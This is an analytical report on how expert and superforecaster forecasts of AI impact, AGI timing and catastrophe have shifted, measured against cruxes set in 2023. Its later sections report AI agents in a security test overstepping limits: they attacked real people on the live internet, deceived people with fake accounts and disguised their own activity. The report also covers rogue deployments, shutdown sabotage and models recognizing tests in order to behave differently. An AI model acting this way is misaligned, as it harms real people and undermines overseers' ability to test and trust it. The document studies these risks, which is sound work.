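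The 5% figure also depends on the question's wording. When Grace and colleagues asked directly about extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, the median was 5% or 10%, depending on the version of the question. A different team's 2019 survey of researchers from two of the same conferences found a median of 2% for extremely bad outcomes. A difference of a few points between surveys is therefore weak evidence that anyone has changed their mind.

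Researchers had meanwhile come to take more seriously the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning, one of the main conceptual arguments, that a very capable system may do exactly what it was asked and still produce something nobody wanted. In 2023, after reading a summary of the argument, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and researchers rated it as more important and harder than in 2016. They were less convinced that AI systems would seek power. Of 11 traits that leading AI systems might have in 2043, taking actions to gain power was the only one the median researcher thought less likely than not.

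A later study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked 272 experts to rate the probability and severity of 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Its results can't extend this series because those ratings aren't estimates of the chance of extinction.

### A panel that forecasts every month

The best recent evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025 and plans to run through 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the institute weights to match the US population.

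Each monthly round, or wave, covers a theme such as science, jobs or security. Panelists give probabilities or ranges of values and explain their reasoning in writing. Most of the questions will eventually have a clear answer. The first three waves produced 1.7 million words of explanation. Not every panelist answers every wave, and LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 experts and 58 superforecasters.

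The tournament's experts had signed up to debate existential risk, whereas most of the panel's experts qualified through their standing in computer science, economics, industry or policy. The panel experts' fields made little difference to their forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups in the early waves, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. Economists were not noticeably more skeptical of AI progress than people who work in the industry. Experts and superforecasters also mostly agreed, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress.

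### How much will AI matter by 2040?

The first wave asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, and Wave 8 asked again between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Panelists spread their probability over the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact. The average answers in 2026, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, were:

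| Level | AI is comparable to | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or below | A technology of the decade, like credit cards, or less | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8 | A technology of the century, like electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9 | A technology of the millennium, like agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10 | A technology of the epoch, like the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Multiplying each level by the probability a person gave it and adding the results gives that person's average level. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89. Moving 20 percentage points of probability from level 8 to level 9 would raise a person's average by 0.20. The public's average hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

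Forecasts of impact have risen, though not dramatically. About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than that. But one point on this scale separates credit cards from electricity, so many of the 74% may have changed their minds noticeably. The level that superforecasters most often rated most likely rose from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

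Superforecasters revised their forecasts more, which narrowed the gap between the two groups from 0.36 to 0.17, and they may have done so because they had more to correct. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most.

The scale measures how much AI will matter, not whether its effects will be good, so these forecasts are not forecasts of risk. An AI that ended most disease and one that ended humanity would both rank very high. The superforecasters had raised their forecasts of impact by more than the experts had, and they were also more hopeful about the result. In the same wave, 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 57.5%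 of experts.

### When will AGI arrive?

Wave 8 also asked when artificial general intelligence would exist, using a demanding definition. A commercially available system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The question would resolve when more than half of the panel agreed that such a system existed. The median expert forecast 2050, and the median superforecaster forecast 2047.

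Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Panelists first estimated the chance of that, and the median in both groups was 80%. Someone with exactly these median views would therefore see a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (or 2047), which is half of 80%. On the same assumption, the median expert gave a 75% chance by 2065, so someone with the median expert's views would put the date for an even chance overall somewhere in the late 2050s.

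The institute had not asked this question before, so the answers can't be used to measure change within the panel, but older forecasts suggest a large shift among superforecasters. In the survey after the 2022 tournament, their median chance of AGI by 2070 was 13%. The superforecasters who rated Carlsmith's premises in 2023 gave it a 40% chance by the same year. The 2026 medians imply a 40% chance by 2047. The definitions differ and the people are not all the same, but it is hard to explain so large a change by wording alone.

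Superforecasters used to expect advanced AI later than experts did, but on this question they now expect it slightly earlier. Much of the dispute about risk remains, because the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration already expected powerful AI by 2100 and still thought a catastrophe very unlikely. For them, the news since then mainly changes the decade in which they expect powerful AI.

### Forecasting METR's trend

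The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon can be checked much more quickly. They are for the 80% horizon, the length of task at which a model has an 80% chance of success, which is far shorter than the better-known 50% horizon. When METR published the results for GPT-5, tdo (2025) pointed out in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes.

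When Wave 8 opened on April 20, 2026, the longest measured 80% horizon was about 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the growth that experts had expected by the end of the year had occurred within three weeks of the survey's opening.

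The forecasts look like a continuation of an old trend. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR finds that the two horizons grow at similar rates. A horizon of 1.5 hours on April 20 that doubles every seven months reaches 3.4 hours at the end of December, which was the experts' median. But growth had already sped up. In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would raise the horizon from 1.5 hours to about 7.5 by the end of the year.

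Kinniment and colleagues also found that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours. This is a 50% horizon, measured on a new set of harder tasks whose answers a computer can check, so it isn't directly comparable with the panel's 3.4 hours. If the ratio between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons still held, 27 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of about five hours. That would already be well above the medians for December, but the ratio may have changed, and it could differ on the new tasks.

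The panel's longer forecast looks even more cautious. The median expert gave a 50% chance that a model would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. The median superforecaster gave 2028 for the same milestone, and the public gave 2037. Yet a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026 would reach eight hours by about the end of February 2027 if it doubled every seven months, and by October 2026 if it doubled every 3.6 months. A horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 would have to double only about once every three years to reach eight hours at the end of 2030.

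Panelists might have had reasons to expect such a slowdown, such as the possibility that investment would fall sharply or that METR would run out of tasks long enough to measure further progress. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already acknowledged in January that its updated set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. But forecasters have also underestimated steady trends before, as they did in the 2022 tournament, and even people close to the measurements have made this mistake. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee found that their January 2026 forecasts for the whole year already looked much too conservative a month later.

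Forecasting AGI from progress on software tasks requires a further inference. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less time. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Newsroom America reports that models in METR's November study were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

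### What did panelists give as reasons?

Panelists mostly cited recent trends and practical obstacles in their written explanations. In Wave 4, from late 2025, some argued that AI agents were improving so quickly that companies would earn far more without hiring more people. Others saw high share prices and the rush to build data centers as signs of a bubble. The two groups often gave similar forecasts for opposite reasons, which the medians don't show.

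In one forecast from that wave, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI score on a test of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader replied that this meant solving five of 15 problems. Earlier models had solved only one each, but three different problems between them. By the reader's count, GPT-5.2 had therefore added two problems to what AI could already solve, a smaller advance than the jump in the best single score suggests.

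Wave 5 led to a dispute about how to summarize such reasons. It asked when AI would beat a superforecaster score on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2033. The institute's blog post described superforecasters as the "most bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the post had left out what the superforecasters thought the milestone would mean.

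Many respondents doubted that beating the score would mean much. The score came from a single exercise in 2024, while AI systems answer new questions, so the comparison depends on statistical adjustments for difficulty. Many of the questions concern weather, sports or financial data, where access to data matters more than judgment. The institute also tests several systems every two weeks, and one panelist expected that "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Superforecasters were among those who made these points most explicitly.

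Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in how people read the result, but its complaint is fair. Forecasters may predict an early date because they think AI is very capable or because they think the test is weak, and readers can tell which only from the written reasons.

The forecast date may have been about right, or even too late. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the institute announced in July 2026 that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* repeated that the systems were being compared with a human score frozen two years earlier. Matching the forecasters also falls short of winning, which was the subject of the Wave 5 question.

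### A misreported question about rapid progress

An early wave described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, finishes years of research in days or weeks, and outperforms any human software engineer. The institute first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would look most like the rapid scenario.

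The question actually asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal shows why the difference matters. Suppose an expert sees a 20% chance of rapid progress, and thinks 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. Given how the institute scores this question, the expert's best answer is the average of those two shares, weighted by the probability of each outcome: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. An expert who reports 26% may therefore believe the chance of rapid progress is only 20%. With different assumptions about the panel, the same belief would lead to a different answer.

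Nobody knows how many panelists did this calculation. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. The institute corrected its wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended asking about the panel's future opinion, saying that this gives them something to score in 2030. Karger added that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. That is a reasonable defense of the report, since this question was one of 18, but the question was also the closest to what many readers wanted to know.

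Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected that even the slow scenario has robots making coffee and unloading the dishwasher in some homes by 2030. Anyone who expected less than that had no lower option, and calling so much progress "slow" may have nudged other answers upward.

### Did the panel ask about catastrophe?

The first waves did not include questions about risk. When the panel launched, a team member told an interested reader that the institute usually studied risk in separate projects but would include some risk questions in later waves. In Wave 9, in May and June 2026, panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. This is close to the tournament's definition of catastrophe, so the medians from 2022 are a useful comparison. The new medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting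 Major Risks from AI*.

| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts, if progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel experts, if progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The panel's experts give forecasts for 2050 and 2100 close to those of the 2022 superforecasters when they assume slow progress, and close to those of the 2022 AI experts when they assume rapid progress. The two sides in 2022 may have disagreed partly because they pictured different speeds, but that probably isn't the full explanation, since assuming AGI by 2070 did not close the gap in the tournament's follow-up survey.

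The table doesn't show whether estimates of risk have risen or fallen since 2022. For 2050 and 2100, even the figures for rapid progress are no higher than those the tournament's AI experts gave without assuming anything about speed. That doesn't mean estimates have fallen, because the new panel includes many economists and policy researchers, while the tournament attracted people already interested in existential risk. The institute's summary gives only the experts' medians, so we don't know whether superforecasters, who have changed their forecasts of timing and impact the most, have also changed their forecasts of catastrophe. To find out whether anyone's estimate is changing, researchers would have to ask the same people again, as was done for impact in Wave 8.

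In their forecasts for 2100, these experts consider a catastrophe five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. Bouchard's objection is relevant because Wave 9 used a slow scenario much like the earlier one. AI still becomes a capable assistant in that scenario, so the 2% forecast might have been lower for a scenario in which AI stalled.

A person's overall forecast will usually move by less than a factor of five, because few people start out certain that progress will be slow. Using the median figures, someone who considered only these two scenarios and thought them equally likely would put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 6%. If recent results made them 80% sure of rapid progress, that would rise to 8.4%. The same results could easily bring their forecast date for AGI forward by a decade or more.

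The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Panelists most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. None of these causes requires an AI that seeks power for itself, so a superforecaster can expect AI to do serious damage without accepting most of the argument that worried the concerned group in 2023.

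Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster AI progress matters because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. This conceptual argument links the measured trend to risk. The two groups disagreed about whether a disaster could grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some panelists thought smaller disasters would come first and lead to protective rules in time.

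## Which of the events named in 2023 have happened, and how do the two sides read them?

Most of the cruxes from the 2023 adversarial collaboration resolve by 2030, and by December 2026 about half of that time had passed.

The table compares eight of the questions with what has happened so far. "Not met" means only that the event hasn't happened yet. The two groups' initial median forecasts of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 were 25% and 0.1%.

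| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Skeptics: chance | Concerned: forecast if it happens | Skeptics: forecast if it happens | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% | Met |
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% | 25% | 0.12% | Unclear |
| Four peer-reviewed demonstrations of convergent sub-goals | 65% | 14% | 21% | 0.15% | Unclear |
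| Power-seeking with sustained deception of experts | 15% | 5% | 18% | 0.22% | Unclear |
| A developer tries to disable a costly system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% | 0.2% | Not met |
| METR or a similar group finds the three dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% | Not met |
| The US government requires testing before release | 80% | 10% | 21% | 0.1% | Not met |
| Superforecasters' median for extinction reaches 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% | Not due until 2030 |

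Only one of the eight has clearly happened, and both groups had said that it would hardly affect their forecasts.

### Mathematics, code and regulation

Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether an AI system would be responsible for solving an unsolved Millennium Prize problem, an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or the Collatz conjecture. An AI counts as responsible if a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers agrees that people found the key pieces of the solution by prompting it. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November. A dispute over who first had the idea behind the Navier–Stokes proof might complicate a panel's ruling on that problem, but one solution is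 enough, and the Riemann hypothesis is on both Hilbert's list and the Millennium list.

On the one question with a clear answer, the skeptics had given the event twice the probability that the concerned group did. The participants had planned their updates for the event happening at any time before 2030, so those updates don't account for it happening more than three years early. James, a skeptic, had said that his view of the risk would be "substantially different" for the 22nd century or later. He thought it would take a long time to build AGI, more time for it to become misaligned, and a long time again for it to kill everyone. Fast progress in mathematics weakens only the first of those reasons.

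The coding question was whether an AI could "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines", and its status is unclear. AI can now work on programs of that length. In July 2026 the developer Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. But a program can pass all its tests and still contain bugs, and one successful project doesn't show that an AI would succeed reliably. The answer therefore depends on how strictly a judge reads "reliably" and "bug-free".

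The groups were much further apart on regulation. The concerned group gave an 80% chance, and the skeptics 10%, that the US government would implement "regulation requiring testing of AI systems before they are deployed". It has not done so. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six large companies had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, but those commitments are voluntary. If the chance of such a rule were the same every year, someone who started at 80% and saw half the period pass without one should now give it about a 55% chance (1 − √0.2). This estimate is crude because pressure for regulation could be growing.

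Neither group's median forecast of catastrophe depended on this rule. But one concerned participant lowered their forecast from 21% to 18% during the study because the United States and the European Union had begun to seem likely to adopt useful regulation. Developments in the United States now give that person some reason to raise it again.

### The July 2026 incident

UK AISI's cybersecurity test of July 2026, in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people, is the most relevant new evidence on how AI systems behave. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on simulated company networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). The other five models took no such actions in their 44 runs.

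One agent took most of the 19 actions as part of a single long effort. It submitted malicious code, invented people to vouch for the code, and sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI tools, to run harmful code. When someone challenged its code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

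UK AISI says the agent did all this to finish the task. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because the agent behaved the same way in other runs where it had all the information it needed. Nobody had told the agent not to deceive people, because the institute had not thought that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

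Three of the 2023 questions are about behavior like this, and the incident comes close to each without clearly meeting any.

*Sustained deception.* The question required "a significant concrete example of power-seeking behavior", in the form of an actual ability to keep deceiving human experts. The agent kept trying, but the software's maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. It is also debatable whether an agent trying to finish a hacking exercise was seeking power. The status is unclear because a strict judge would say that the incident doesn't qualify, while a lenient one might disagree.

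The conditions in the question about disabling a system have not all been met. The agent manipulated people into acting on its behalf and attempted cyberattacks. Rosenberg and colleagues listed manipulating people in this way and carrying out cyberattacks among the behaviors that would count as power-seeking. But the question also requires the developer to try to disable or destroy the system. UK AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert and cut off internal access to its most capable models, but it is a tester, not the developer. Researchers then continued to use Mythos 5 for follow-up experiments.

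*Convergent sub-goals.* This event requires at least four peer-reviewed examples from different domains, and the July incident counts as at most one. The experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism are another, disputed candidate. In 2023 Gus, a skeptic, had already reviewed one paper claiming such a result and expected more. It is unclear whether the event has happened, because papers making the claim are easier to find than agreement that they have shown it.

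### A predicted failure or a badly run test?

Nobody appears to have asked the 22 participants what they make of the incident, so this report has to infer their likely readings from what they argued in 2023.

The concerned group could say that the incident looks like something they predicted. Stella argued that training might reproduce good human behavior in familiar situations without the mental processes that produce it in people, and that such a system "might then behave in unintended ways" in a sufficiently new situation. Järviniemi and colleagues found something similar in follow-up experiments. They took the record of the attack, stopped it just before the agent submitted its code, and edited the summary that the model uses as its memory to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model then continued in a simulation.

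After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. It still attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in just three models.

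Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They did not test this explanation. Doing so would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

A skeptic would see a badly designed test. UK AISI had left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards, as it normally did to measure models' full capabilities, and the public can't use the models in that form. The institute accepts that its choices partly enabled the behavior. It found no evidence of real-world harm. Its staff noticed the problem, contained it quickly and changed their procedures, much as Hank, one of the skeptics, had expected people to react when AI behaved in increasingly harmful ways. Another skeptic, James, thought AI experts underrate safeguards that are very good but not perfect. He could point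 out that one explicit instruction stopped the attack in 22 of 25 samples.

The skeptic is right that these rates don't apply to ordinary use, but the way the behavior was detected is less reassuring. Nobody was watching the test as it ran. The behavior began on July 25, and the security team noticed it on July 28 through general monitoring of data leaving the system. UK AISI writes that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on alert people, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. A 12% failure rate after an explicit instruction would also be alarming in a system that many people rely on, though a sample of 25 gives only a rough estimate.

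Anthropic has since looked for similar cases on a much larger scale. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It did not find the fourth, from January 2026, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

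Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is probably too low an estimate for agents working on hard tasks with open internet access. Anthropic deliberately included many transcripts from tests that had nothing to do with hacking, where a model may have had no chance to attack anyone. Nobody knows how many of the 481 million gave a model both a reason and an opportunity to attack. The search also relied on one Claude model to judge the work of others, although it did find the four known cases again. The other figure, nine in 43, is too high an estimate for everyday use.

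In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the incidents not only to test design but also to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: reasoning that favors a convenient conclusion, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Both problems can occur in an AI that does not want power, so the incidents support the concerned group's claims about unintended behavior much more than its claims about permanent loss of control.

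### Low risk because the models can't do much harm yet

The METR question is the strongest crux for bringing the two groups together. The answer is "yes" only if leading models are found to be able to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". METR has published no finding that strong.

The closest match to the events named in 2023 is in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust.

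The conditions of the 2023 question have not been met, because "plausibly" is weaker than the conclusion it requires, and an operation that people can find and shut down has not evaded deactivation. Still, the finding is closer to a "yes" than the skeptics' 1% would suggest. If the chance were the same every year, a concerned participant who began at 25% should now give about 13% for the rest of the period. That assumption is doubtful, because METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

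The lack of a worse finding is also a little less reassuring than it seems. METR let any company leave the exercise silently before that company approved the release of its private information. METR also admits that it dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. According to the report, the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, and the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm. Severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely to run through all of a model's behavior, and safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining danger.

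*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light, since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

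A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had much better access to private data. It also found that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic uses as an early warning about automated AI research.

Skeptics mainly emphasize that outside evaluators with no obvious reason to favor the company looked for serious danger and judged it low. Concerned readers care more about why the danger was low. If models are safe mainly because they can't do much, they will stop being safe as they improve, unless alignment and safeguards improve too. METR has measured very fast growth in capabilities.

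The concerned reader has the stronger argument here, though it settles less than it seems to. Both groups in 2023 would have expected a low risk from the models of 2026, so the verdict is little help in deciding between them. METR's explanation is evidence against the idea that developers already have the problem under control, but it doesn't show that they will fail to control it in the decades before 2100. Forecasts of 0.1% and 25% disagree about how likely that failure is.

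Anthropic's own risk rating has risen. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company described the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models as "very low but not negligible". The 2026 rating was "low", but it covers a differently defined threat, so comparing the two gives only a rough idea of the direction.

### What happens when a model suspects a test?

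All of this evidence comes from tests, and AI models increasingly infer that they may be in one. This makes the results harder to interpret, and how they should be read depends on what exactly the model infers.

A model that thinks the people in a scenario are fictional might attack them, as a player does in a computer game, even if it would never attack anyone real. Its bad behavior in the test is then weak evidence that it would behave badly outside it. A model might also behave well only because it thinks someone is checking, in which case its good behavior is weak evidence that it would behave well when unobserved.

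A made-up example shows the size of the two effects. Suppose that when neither model suspects anything, an unsafe model (one that would attack real people) attacks in 60% of tests and a safe model attacks in 2%. Suppose also that the safe model attacks in 60% of tests if it believes the targets are fictional, and the unsafe model attacks in only 2% if it believes someone is checking its conduct. The table gives the likelihood ratio of each result for an unsafe model compared with a safe one.

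| | Model attacks | Model doesn't attack |
|---|---|---|
| No suspicion | 30 | 0.41 |
| Half the time, it thinks the targets are fictional | 1.9 | 0.58 |
| Half the time, it thinks someone is checking its conduct | 15.5 | 0.70 |

The belief that the targets are fictional removes most of the evidence an attack would provide. The belief that someone is checking weakens the evidence from good behavior more, because an unsafe model now produces a clean result 70% as often as a safe one does. If either belief were present every time, safe and unsafe models would produce each result equally often, so the test couldn't distinguish them.

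Both kinds of suspicion appeared in UK AISI's experiments. One of Mythos 5's arguments for treating its targets as simulated was that the maintainer must be an AI agent, because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools. A human programmer who uses such tools would have the same file, so it isn't evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Because these errors all favor continuing the task, they look more like excuses than honest confusion. However, depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

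Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 behaved much better, but it also showed more awareness that someone might be evaluating its alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether newer models improved because of better training or because they recognized the test. Both explanations could be true, and counting attacks can't distinguish between them. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from the experiments based on the incident because it recognized simulations too often for them to trust the results.

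Researchers can try to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026), an earlier laboratory study, placed models in artificial work settings and varied conditions such as how much freedom they had and whether they faced replacement. None of the models could reliably tell records of these tests from records of real use. Souly still listed the models' awareness of being evaluated as a limitation. Tests realistic enough to fool one generation of models may also fail to fool the next.

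The July incident avoids part of the problem because the people were real, so Mythos 5's actions could have hurt them whatever it believed. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation, both for this reason and because some models say that they are in a simulation even during ordinary use. That seems right, because a model that wrongly decides real people are fictional is dangerous even if it would never knowingly harm anyone.

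The recommendation does not restore the value of good behavior as evidence, and several of the 2023 forecasts depend on it. If capable models learn to recognize METR's tests, for example, years without an alarming finding should reassure the concerned group less than its members expected. The skeptics, who wanted demonstrations instead of theory, now need a theory of what the model believed during a demonstration in order to interpret the result.

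### Have superforecasters revised their estimates of extinction?

No superforecaster group appears to have published a new estimate of AI-caused extinction since the 2023 study. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast how likely an AI-caused catastrophe is, but the institute's summary left out the superforecasters' medians.

This leaves open the skeptics' most informative question, whether the tournament superforecasters' median will have reached 5% by 2030. The median was 0.38% in 2022, and raising it to 5% would take evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 14. Four independent observations would be enough if each were twice as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that is not. The events of 2026 don't clearly include four such observations. The attack on the software maintainer, the simulations that followed and METR's reviews of Anthropic's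 report all concern much the same models, so they are not fully independent. A superforecaster who blames the July attack on a badly designed test would also give it a likelihood ratio close to 1.

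## What do people who changed their estimates say changed them?

Until superforecasters publish new estimates, the best evidence of what changes minds comes from people who revised a forecast and explained why. Rosenberg and colleagues listed the first and last forecasts of all 22 participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, along with any reasons the participants gave.

### Why the 2023 participants moved

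The table covers the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts of an existential catastrophe.

| First forecast | Last forecast | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 55% | AI might take over without wiping people out |
| 60% | 30% | Public awareness had grown, making a slowdown of AI research more likely |
| 25% | 20% | People had taken the risk more seriously than expected |
| 22.9% | 17.5% | Fewer species than expected had died out after humans arose |
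| 21% | 18% | The US and EU seemed likely to regulate AI usefully |
| 4% | 2.4% | None given |

Together these forecasts fell by 55 percentage points. The three people who cited the reaction of governments or the public account for 38 of those points, 30 of them from one person. The participant who began at 65% was still almost as worried about losing control, but had come to give a 10% chance to a takeover that leaves people alive, perhaps because the AI wants them for trade with distant aliens. The study's definition didn't count that outcome.

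Five skeptics raised their forecasts. The one with the largest rise in percentage points, from 0.4% to 1.1%, was worried about a period when AIs are gaining control over people but are not yet clearly superior. They compared it to the "Thucydides Trap", the idea that war becomes likely when a rising power challenges an established one. Another went from 0.1% to 0.12%, partly because AI might be so useful that people would let it into dangerous settings. A third went from 0.05% to 0.07% because progress was outpacing efforts to act responsibly and 77 years is a long time.

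A fourth skeptic raised their estimate from 0.1% to 0.3% after realizing that the definition covered a collapse before 2100 that led to extinction later, and after learning how worried some of AI's developers were, including Geoffrey Hinton. They lowered it to 0.2% after working out that such a collapse would mean the deaths of about 85% of humanity. The fifth expected to become more worried, which was inconsistent with their forecast. They raised the forecast tenfold twice, the second time with "very little in the way of logic".

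Four skeptics ended with lower forecasts than they started with. One started at 3% and went up after discussing instrumental convergence and hearing that a particular person was more worried than expected, but ended at 2% because they thought new rules would probably restrict open-source work and cause AI to stagnate. Another moved from 1.5% to 1% to match a calculation on another question. A third went from 0.2% to 0.1% because their answers to Carlsmith's premises implied a figure about 100 times smaller. The last dropped from 0.1% to 0.01% without explaining why, then doubled their forecast to 0.02% because most other people's were higher.

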